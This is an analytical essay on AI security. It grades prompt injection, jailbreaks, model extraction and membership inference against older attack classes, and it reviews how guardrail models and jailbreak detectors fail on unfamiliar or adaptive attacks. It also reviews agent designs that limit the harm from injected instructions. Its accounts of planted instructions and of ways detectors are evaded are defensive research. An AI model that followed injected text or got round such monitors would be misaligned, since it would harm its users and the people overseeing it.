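Model extraction copies a model that its owner wants to keep secret. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model and see its outputs but not its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker could use these outputs to reconstruct models behind several online services. For the simplest models, each output gives an equation with the parameters as unknowns, and an attacker with enough equations can solve for them. With larger models, attackers often settle for a copy that performs about as well as the original.

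Model extraction resembles the older practice of reverse engineering, in which someone works out how a product functions by studying its behaviour. The usual defences, such as limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones, are also used by other online services. Researchers have also extracted models by measuring electromagnetic signals and by using Rowhammer, both older attacks applied to a new target. Model extraction therefore belongs only in the loose count of new classes.

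Other attacks reveal facts about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether the data included a particular record. This can be damaging if, for instance, everyone in the data has the same rare disease, because membership then reveals a person's diagnosis. Training reduces a model's errors on its training examples, so in a simple version of the attack, an unusually small error suggests that the record was among them. Homer and colleagues introduced membership inference in 2008 without a machine-learning model. They tested whether a person's DNA had contributed to published genetic statistics.

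An even earlier related attack dates from 2003, when Dinur and Nissim showed how to reconstruct private records from statistics about a database. Their work led to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one record from published results. Publishers usually meet the limit by adding random noise, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. When researchers began using membership inference against trained models, differential privacy already existed and developers could apply it to training, so the attack on models fails the defence test.

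Dinur and Nissim's attack is more plausibly a new class than the later attacks on models. It disproved the assumption that publishing only totals protects the people whose data they summarise, and it prompted a new kind of defence. It belongs in the middle count because researchers had shown in the 1970s that database queries could be combined to single out one person. The dated table omits it, which shows how a history of well-known software attacks can miss a class that developed in statistics.

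### Prompt injection and SQL injection

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any relevant documents into a single sequence of tokens. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so if a document contains text worded as an instruction, the model may follow it.

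Prompt injection is arguably an old class of attack aimed at a new target, because it works like other forms of injection. Vassilev and colleagues call the underlying flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, and MITRE's entry for injection includes prompt injection. On this view, the attack belongs in the loose count.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, disagrees in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can keep them apart with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database never reads the input as a command.

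A language model does not distinguish instructions from data, so prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. Developers can label the parts of a prompt that are only data, or train the model to prioritize the instructions. David C argues that these measures make an attack less likely to succeed but do not enforce a boundary. Blocking known malicious phrases is weaker still, because attackers can reword them without limit. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

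He argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because a developer who expects a complete fix may not limit the damage a successful attack can do. SQL injection was publicly known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases. It took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

His argument affects the grade because the older forms of injection count as one class partly due to their shared defence, keeping data separate from commands. That defence is not available for prompt injection, so prompt injection passes the defence test for now. If someone built a model with a truly separate channel for instructions, prompt injection would look more like a late addition to the older class.

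### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* is based on events about 11 years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

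Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system's operators, and no way to specify which it was using. His solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without a capability for the billing file could no longer get the compiler to overwrite it just by knowing its name.

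An AI agent lets a language model use tools to take actions, such as sending email or browsing the web. It often acts with its user's authority while reading text written by strangers, so it closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents too. David C is less optimistic because he considers language models "inherently confusable", and he recommends placing limits outside the model. For instance, an agent reading a stranger's email could be limited to the stranger's privileges.

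Capabilities can stop an agent from using authority it was never given. They help less when the task requires authority that an attacker could misuse. An assistant that reads incoming email and sends replies needs permission to do both, and a malicious message could influence the replies. Fixed code would determine how Hardy's compiler used its capabilities, but a model's use of its tools depends partly on text the attacker wrote.

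In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted information must not influence trusted results. An AI agent that has to read strangers' text to decide what to do will struggle to meet that requirement.

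Prompt injection therefore has two published precedents, and it broke the boundary developers had assumed between their own instructions and the rest of the prompt. The middle count still fits it best. Limiting privileges is a very old defence, but it mainly reduces the harm from an attack that has already succeeded, so it is a weak reason to move prompt injection to the loose count.

### Whether jailbreaks have a precedent

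In prompt injection, a third party often attacks the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks a restriction that the developer placed on the model. Vassilev and colleagues add this kind of misuse to the traditional goals of making a system unavailable, corrupting its results and exposing private information. But the goal has precedents outside AI. People have long broken copy protection, and "jailbreak" already meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone.

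The method is more unusual. A login program checks a password regardless of why the user wants to get in, but a language model's response can depend on the reasons a user gives. The closest precedent is social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person with access to something. Karger and Schell's fake update on forged stationery is an example. Organisations have responded with procedures such as requiring a second person to approve a request.

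Some of those procedures also work for AI. A separate check on a model's output, for example, works much like a second person's approval. But a clerk who turns away a suspicious caller may remember the call and warn colleagues. Someone attacking a model can often start a new conversation that contains nothing from the failed attempt, unless the company monitors users and bans those who keep trying.

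Only some jailbreaks work by persuasion. Attackers find others through automated searches for text that changes the model's output. These are more like adversarial examples, with words in place of pixels, than attempts to deceive a person.

Jailbreaks fail the precedent test if earlier work on deceiving people counts, and it should, because that work was specific enough to contain useful advice for defenders. Whether they pass the defence test is harder to judge. Older software had no equivalent to training a model to refuse, but training it on examples of attacks extends adversarial training, and content filters and account bans are old defences. For now, jailbreaks fit best in the loose count.

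### Grading the attacks

| Attack | No published precedent | Defeats an assumption | Needs a new kind of defence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing records from statistics, 2003 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Middle |
| Data poisoning, 2006 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Middle |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Middle, provisional |
| Model extraction, 2016 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Loose |
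| Membership inference against models, 2017 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Loose |
| Backdoor poisoning, 2017 | Fails | Passes | Doubtful | Loose |
| Prompt injection, 2022 | Fails | Passes | Passes so far | Middle, provisional |
| Jailbreaks of language models | Fails | Passes | Doubtful | Loose, provisional |

None of these attacks is in the strict count. Two attacks that belong in the middle count, data poisoning and the reconstruction of records, are missing from the dated table. Adding them would raise the middle count from 13 to 15 and the chance of at least one new class in five years from 70 to 75 per cent. The three attacks in the middle count that target AI systems appeared with gaps of seven and nine years between them, so they do not form a burst like the one that began in 1995.

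### What the catalogues have added

Catalogues of attacks on AI have grown quickly, mostly by adding known mechanisms in new settings, so their growth does not by itself show that this list of eight is incomplete.

NIST's taxonomy has changed the least. The 2024 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, already covered adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on privacy. In a presentation, Vassilev lists prompt injection, agents and supply-chain attacks among the main updates for 2025, and mentions a search that found more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them, published between 2021 and July 2024. The 2025 taxonomy groups the attacks it covers into a few families. It describes agents as vulnerable to many of the same attacks as the models they rely on, with worse consequences because agents can act.

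*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* always lists ten risks for applications that use language models, so its editors can only replace, rename or reorder them. The 2025 edition added two categories, one for leaks of the developer's hidden instructions and one for weaknesses in how a system stores and looks up text for a model. Both cover ways to expose or corrupt information in a new component.

Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the August 2026 edition of the list moved eight of the ten entries and renamed one. Akamai, which sells security services, also found that the list largely kept the existing risks. SC Media links the changes partly to the growing use of agents. Prompt injection again ranked first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects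 practitioners' concerns more than the number of attacks.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour towards AI systems, has expanded the most. It launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2021), and by November 2025 it had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with outside companies contributed more than 45 of the techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, which should prevent delays as long as the one for transient execution in CWE.

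MITRE's *Updates* (2025) names the 15 entries added in one release that September. Sorted by what the attacker does, they look familiar:

| What the attacker does | New entries | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out how a system is set up | 4 | An agent's knowledge, tools and triggers |
| Plants instructions | 4 | An agent's memory, conversations and delayed triggers |
| Collects data | 3 | AI services, their document stores and agents' tools |
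| Steals passwords or other credentials | 2 | Document stores and agents' settings |
| Changes a system's settings | 1 | An agent's configuration |
| Sends stolen data out | 1 | An agent's tools |

The entries on memory come closest to a new mechanism. An instruction planted in an agent's memory can influence later conversations. Cross-site scripting can involve a similar delay between planting a script and running it. The September release also changed the name of an older technique for compromising a model's plug-ins so that the name refers to agents' tools.

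The same release introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique, which shows whether it has worked in research, been demonstrated on a realistic system or been used by attackers in a real incident. The labels will make it easier to tell when a technique moved from publication to use, which is hard to reconstruct for older attacks.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 16 tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at each stage. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it described them using ATLAS techniques. This is only modest evidence that the attacks were familiar, because analysts who start from a catalogue tend to fit what they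 find into it.

MITRE has also begun adding attacks that involve AI to ATT&CK, its general catalogue. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version includes techniques that target AI systems, techniques that use AI, and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

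## How AI defences perform against attacks they were not trained on

Many defences for AI systems are trained models. A guardrail model, for example, is trained on labelled examples to classify each request to a chatbot as safe or harmful. Such defences often score above 98 per cent on attacks like those in their training data. The share of unfamiliar attacks they catch ranges from almost none to almost all.

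### The held-out design

Researchers measure how a defence handles unfamiliar attacks by testing it on held-out attacks, which they keep out of its training data. They sort known attacks into families, such as jailbreaks that use role play and jailbreaks written in other languages. They then train the defence on every family but one and record how many attacks from the missing family it catches. They usually repeat this, leaving out each family in turn. They also count how many harmless inputs the defence blocks, because one that blocked everything would catch every attack.

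When a defence is tested on a family of attacks left out of its training, the drop from its score on familiar attacks measures how much it depended on having seen that family. In an invented example, a detector catches 99 per cent of role-play jailbreaks after training on some of them, but 60 per cent after training only on other families. The missing examples account for the 39-point difference.

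Many tests do not sort attacks by family before dividing them into training and test sets. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for "zero-day" jailbreaks and reports 99.96 per cent accuracy. But the paper describes splitting one collection of prompts into 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 15 per cent for testing. A split like this puts prompts from the same family in both the training and test sets, so it measures performance on new examples of familiar attacks.

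Even a properly held-out attack family is usually a variant rather than a new class, because researchers can hold out only attacks they already know about, and the families in one study generally share a goal and a mechanism. A defence that misses these variants will probably miss new classes too, but it may still miss a new class even if it catches them all.

### Unforeseen distortions of images

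Researchers used this design on image classifiers before chatbots were common. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the correct label unchanged. They trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of distortion. For their benchmark they set aside six kinds, including artificial snow, artificial fog and warping, and asked other researchers not to train on them.

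The score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one trained for the attack. One classifier, trained against small changes to every pixel, scored 89.1 on that distortion but averaged 37.5 on the six unforeseen ones. A classifier with no such training scored 7.3 on the pixel changes and averaged 14.0 on the unforeseen ones, so the training carried over only partly to other distortions.

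As the pixel changes used in training grew, the classifiers' average score on unforeseen attacks rose to 42.3 and then fell to 31.8. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more kinds of attack did not easily improve the results. All the attacks tested were adversarial examples, so the classifiers did poorly on variants of a single class of attack.

### Guardrail models on unseen prompts

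*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models from companies such as Google, IBM and Meta on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting.

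The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2 per cent, so it was wrong about half the time on both sets. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points either way.

Part of the drop in some models' scores comes from the mix of prompts rather than from unfamiliar attacks. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, which raises its score on the public set. The table therefore uses Young's totals to estimate accuracy on harmful prompts alone, with ranges that cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

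| Guardrail model | All public prompts (%) | All new prompts (%) | Harmful public prompts (%) | Harmful new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's drop also disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. Qwen3Guard-8B still loses more than 50 points, so its drop needs another explanation.

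#### Whether the test prompts had leaked

Young suggests test contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test material. A guardrail model trained on the public prompts could score well by recognising them. Young adds that the results cannot prove this, because the new prompts may have been unfamiliar in style or simply harder. Young also warns that the new prompts may favour the kinds of attack their author expected to succeed.

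If the public prompts leaked, 91.0 per cent is too high an estimate of how well the model handles even familiar kinds of attack. If the new prompts were harder, some of the drop would remain even after training on similar ones. Researchers could test for leakage by writing fresh prompts in the style of the public collections. If accuracy on those stayed near 91 per cent, leakage would be an unlikely cause.

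Test prompts can end up in the training data by accident, because public collections include prompts from one another. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a "held-out" test set whose 100 jailbreaks come from the same collection as those in the training data, so the same prompt could appear in both unless someone removed the duplicates.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Even without leakage, a detector can fail on new data because it has learned the style of particular datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied detectors that examine a language model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total and held out one dataset at a time, which tests a change of source as well as a change of attack.

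The main measure was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For detectors built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this chance was 99.6 per cent with an ordinary split and 91.2 per cent with held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Results on individual datasets varied much more. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent on one dataset and from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent on another. On a collection of attacks against AI agents, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent, while the one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. An average over held-out datasets is therefore a poor predictor of a detector's performance on a new one.

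Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6 per cent of the time. Seven standard remedies did not eliminate the detector's drop in performance. But removing the dataset-specific cues Fomin had identified barely changed the detector's performance, so Fomin does not claim that those cues caused the drop.

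*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that detectors rely on surface features. A much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on familiar datasets. The researchers also replaced the harmful part of each test prompt with something innocent, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The detectors still flagged most of these prompts as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8 and 37 per cent.

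#### Whether broader training helps

Both studies built detectors on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, which allows a rough comparison of narrow and broad training.

| Training data | HarmBench prompts caught (%) | AdvBench prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful and one harmless dataset (Wang and colleagues) | 7.5–29.0 | 15.2–41.7 |
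| 16 other datasets (Fomin) | 42.8 | 90.8 |

Broader training seems to have helped, although the studies also used different classifiers and harmless data. The benefit was uneven, and after training on 16 datasets the detector still missed more than half of HarmBench, a collection that was already public and widely used.

### A detector that caught almost everything

Nayan, Ji and colleagues reported the opposite result in October 2026, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They built AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. AdvGuard links similar queries within a session and looks for unusually large groups of them. A trained classifier then decides whether the pattern of links looks like an attack.

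The researchers left each of four attack families out of the training data in turn. The classifier caught between 99.90 and 100 per cent of the attacks in the omitted family, averaging 99.98 per cent, with no false alarms.

All four attack families had the same goal, which probably made the test easier. The detector looks for the repeated, similar queries that such attacks tend to produce, so a family the classifier had never seen could still leave a familiar pattern. In a separate experiment, a statistical filter that picked out unusually large groups caught about 100 per cent of attacks on its own, and adding the trained classifier mainly reduced false alarms. The high score on held-out families may therefore have little to do with what the classifier learned from the other families.

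Nayan and colleagues also drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from a single pool, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat a new kind of conversation. When they mixed attacks into three collections of ordinary conversations, the full detector wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 3.4 per cent of harmless queries.

But the task was not easy for every detector. Two existing tools, which judge one query at a time, caught only about 35 and 72 per cent of the attacks from one of the four families. AdvGuard may detect a feature that attacks of this kind can hardly avoid. That would help against variants, but not against an attack without that feature.

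#### How many families a test contains

Lists of attack families can be narrower than they look. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors on 12 published families, but three of these are versions of one persuasion technique produced by different language models. Training a detector on two of the versions and testing it on the third would show very little about how it handles new attacks. In another family, all the published prompts contain the same harmful request, so the researchers made a broader version with 850 different requests to check whether the detectors' results still held.

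The number of families also limits what a good result can show, however many prompts each family contains. Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to count families than prompts. If the four families in the AdvGuard study were a random sample of all families that might appear, a detector that succeeded on all four could still, at 95 per cent confidence, fail on up to 53 per cent of families. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would require success on 59 families in a row.

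### Attacks that appeared after training

In a time-split evaluation, researchers train a defence on attacks from before a certain date and test it on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

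Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts solved most of the problem. The detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, with one false alarm for every 1,000 harmless prompts. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones before each retraining.

The dataset may understate how quickly attacks change. Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 published on a website, weighted by each one's popularity at the time. Much of the change in the data therefore comes from old jailbreaks gaining or losing popularity. The dataset also leaves out multi-message attacks and attacks generated by automated search.

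The researchers then tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, and it caught 9 per cent of one and 12 per cent of the other. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to trying a defence on a different class of attack, because such jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples. However, both kinds were already public.

A second monitor did better on the same attacks, catching 40 and 59 per cent. It checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, and ignores the prompt's wording. On the jailbreaks in the main dataset, however, it caught only 81.5 per cent, while the retrained detector caught 99.8 per cent, both at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

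### Attackers who respond to the defence

Most of these tests used fixed collections of attacks, but real attackers can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. Fomin warns that a detector may do well on held-out datasets and still be vulnerable to someone trying to evade it.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two attacks that revise their queries in response to the chatbot's answers and refusals. The attacks recovered the complete hidden instructions at most 1 per cent of the time. This test is better evidence than a fixed set of attacks would be, but both attacks existed before AdvGuard, so nobody had designed them to defeat it.

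Attacks tailored to a defence have succeeded far more often. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers got past 12 recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also report how much effort an attack takes. In their tests on one model, one kind of attack needed about 20 times as much computation as another to succeed half the time. Attacks could therefore reach the same final success rate against two defences but take far more effort against one of them.

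### What would test the closed-set assumption

Researchers cannot test the closed-set assumption directly because it is about attack primitives that nobody has discovered yet. They could approximate a direct test by choosing the attack families in advance, splitting the data by time and bringing in independent attackers.

Someone other than the defence's developers would group attacks into families by mechanism and publish the grouping before training began. Otherwise the developers could split one technique into several families and do well on each. At least one held-out family should work by a different mechanism from every attack in the training data, as the automatically generated jailbreaks arguably did for Piet and colleagues. The harmless test data should also come from new sources.

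For the time split, the developers would freeze the whole defence on a set date, including any language model it is built on, and test it only on attacks first published after that date. This also guards against contamination, since the training data cannot include prompts that did not yet exist.

A year of new attacks would probably contain only variants of known classes. At the rates estimated earlier for computer security as a whole, the chance of at least one new class in a given year is about 9 per cent for the strict count and 21 per cent for the middle count. To see how a defence handles a new class, researchers would have to run the test for many years or use past discoveries. For instance, they could train a filter only on forms of injection known before 2022 and see whether it catches prompt injection.

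The attackers who test a defence should know how it works and have no stake in its success. Young's prompts came from outside the companies that built the guardrail models, but the prompts did not change in response to what each model blocked. Piet and colleagues used a time split but assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. Evaluators should also set limits on the attackers' time and computing power in advance and publish them, because withstanding a week of attempts is much weaker evidence than withstanding a year of them.

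## What the rate implies for AI defences that assume a fixed set of attacks

A developer who trains a detector on known attacks is betting that future attacks will resemble them. There is a reasonable argument for that bet:

1. Most new attacks recombine known primitives.
2. A defence that covers the primitives therefore covers most new attacks.
3. The remaining attacks are rare enough to accept.

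History supports the claim about recombination. The other two claims are weaker, because known parts can combine in unexpected ways and because the risk from a rare attack depends on how long repair takes.

### Most attacks reuse known parts

None of the 58 zero-days that Stone reviewed from 2021 started a new class, and even prompt injection had published precedents. Defenders detect familiar attacks more easily, so the record probably undercounts new ones. But new attacks could be several times as common as they appear and still be a small minority.

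A more serious objection is that the better a defence stops familiar attacks, the larger the share of successful attacks that belong to new classes. Take the earlier invented year with 10,000 attacks, of which 20 belonged to new classes. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 per cent of the familiar attacks and none of the new ones. About ten familiar attacks and all 20 new ones get through, so new classes account for two-thirds of the successful attacks. If the filter stops only 99 per cent of familiar attacks, new classes account for about a sixth.

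### Known parts, unknown combinations

Even if the set of primitives is closed, so that nobody finds a new basic move, attackers can still combine the known moves in ways defenders have not considered. Twenty moves make 3.2 million sequences of five and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Most would achieve nothing, but defenders cannot examine them all.

Blocking the individual moves would avoid this problem, but legitimate users usually need them. Programs need return instructions, and an email assistant has to read and send messages. The harm comes from the order of the moves and who directs them, so a detector with a complete list of moves would still have to classify combinations it had never seen.

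### How a target supplies new instructions

The list of primitives may not be fixed either, because the system under attack supplies some of them. Security researchers explain this with the idea of a weird machine, an unintended computer that an attacker finds inside a program. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an exploit as a program for such a machine, written as carefully chosen input.

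Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defines the idea formally. A programmer imagines a machine with a definite set of states, such as "waiting for a password" and "logged in". The physical computer has vastly more, because every possible pattern in its memory is a different state. Some correspond to intended states, and others are brief steps between them. The rest are weird states, which the computer can enter through a programming mistake or a hardware fault.

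A program that enters a weird state keeps running, but its ordinary operations act on data that makes no sense in the intended design, so each further input can have an effect the programmer never planned. These effects are the weird machine's instructions. They depend on the program and on the weird state where the attacker starts, and the attacker has to discover what they do. A new program can therefore bring new instructions that are not on any existing list of attacks.

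Bratus and colleagues describe two unrelated routines in ordinary software, one that formats text for display and one that keeps track of free memory. Attackers found that both could be made to write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. This partly supports the closed-set argument, because a list of harmful effects can stay short even while the number of ways to cause them grows. A defence that controls the effect is more likely to last than one that recognises each route to it.

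Dullien compares blocking a single technique to banning one idiom in a programming language. An attacker can usually find another way to express the same thing, and can then reuse it against the same target. He argues that this theory would have predicted the failure of most early defences against return-oriented programming. A commentary in Communications of the ACM similarly concludes that when attackers reuse a target's own mechanisms, separate countermeasures are not enough unless defenders also understand how those mechanisms interact. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) describes a cat-and-mouse game that began in 1988, but it credits vendors with making successful attacks harder by blocking particular primitives, which matters against attackers with limited time or money.

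#### Why a proof covers only its own model

Dullien also shows that some programs can withstand a powerful attacker. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. The attacker may pause it at any moment and flip one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells. Dullien wrote two versions, one that keeps the secrets in a simple array and one that keeps them in linked lists, where each record contains the location of the next.

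In the version with linked lists, a single flipped bit makes the program misread where a record begins, and the attacker can use this to obtain someone else's secret. Dullien proves that flipping a bit gives the attacker no significant advantage against the version with an array. The attacker could achieve the same result without the flip in at most 10,000 extra steps, which are little help in guessing one password out of about four billion. Neither attack changes the order in which the program's instructions run, so perfect control-flow integrity would not have protected the linked-list version.

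The proof covers an attacker who can flip one bit, but not one who can flip two or who learns secrets from the server's response time. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, finds a similar gap in systems that run an untrusted program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Weird machines can appear in these systems when the proof does not rule out every untrusted computation.

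A correct claim can also become false when the system changes. Bratus and colleagues recall a hoax warning that just reading a certain email would harm the reader's computer. Experts laughed because email was then plain text, and reading it couldn't harm a computer. A few years later, email programs began to support content that could run code, and the experts had to warn people not to open messages from strangers.

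### Listing attacks and enforcing properties

Defenders can list the attacks they want to stop or enforce a property, a condition that must hold for any input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the history of injection attacks that "detection lost and structure won".

Parameterised queries are their main example. These queries prevent a user's input from changing the structure of a database command, and a developer can use them without knowing any attacks. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. However, MITRE ranked it second among software weaknesses in 2025, and yearly records of it had risen by almost 1,000. Both can be true, because MITRE counts reported flaws in all kinds of software, however few people use it. Parameterised queries protect only the commands that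 developers write that way, so most of the remaining cases are probably failures to use the fix rather than new attacks that defeat it.

Memory-safe programming languages enforce a broader property: a program cannot use memory outside the intended object or memory it has already released. Memory corruption requires one or the other, so an attacker loses the starting point for many different techniques. *WarGames in memory* (2013) explains that C and C++ instead leave memory management to the programmer and add no automatic checks, in exchange for speed.

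Five of the 17 entries in the dated table of candidate classes depend on memory corruption: buffer overflows, format strings, code reuse, arbitrary computation from reused code, and JIT spraying. A fully memory-safe program written in 1990 would have resisted the last four before anyone published them. It would have had no protection from Rowhammer or transient execution, which exploit the hardware it runs on.

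The number of attacks that memory-safe languages have prevented is harder to measure. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a study in which 87 of 126 official security advisories from 2000 to 2004, or 69 per cent, concerned memory corruption. Memory corruption accounted for 67 per cent of zero-days in 2021 and about 35 per cent in 2025. Safer languages may have contributed to the recent fall, but Google changed what it counted, which makes their effect impossible to isolate.

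### Limiting what an AI agent can do

Because prompt injection has no equivalent of a parameterised query, designers have begun to enforce properties outside the model.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that give up some flexibility to get closer to this goal.

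| Design | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document misclassified |
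| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Distort what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Alter values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

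For example, a user might ask an agent to email today's schedule to a manager. An agent that plans first will decide to read the calendar and send one email to the manager's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry could change what the email says but could not make the agent send another one.

#### What the designs cost

CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines several of these ideas. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a policy before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret.

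Both designs did well on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it targets succeeded. CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text. FIDES stopped every attack in the collection when given suitable policies.

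Some of the smallest reported performance losses come from tests with the policy checks switched off. FIDES's mechanisms reduced task completion by only 6.3 per cent in such a test, but Costa and colleagues found that practical attacks could succeed without the checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on banking tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent.

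Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because it assumes the undefended agent can act freely, whereas real products often ask a person to approve important actions. An agent that can prove an action follows its policy needs to ask less often. Their agent, Prudentia, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with earlier designs. For instance, it can ask a user to approve an emailed list of ten tasks once instead of asking about each task. Fewer requests may also improve security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

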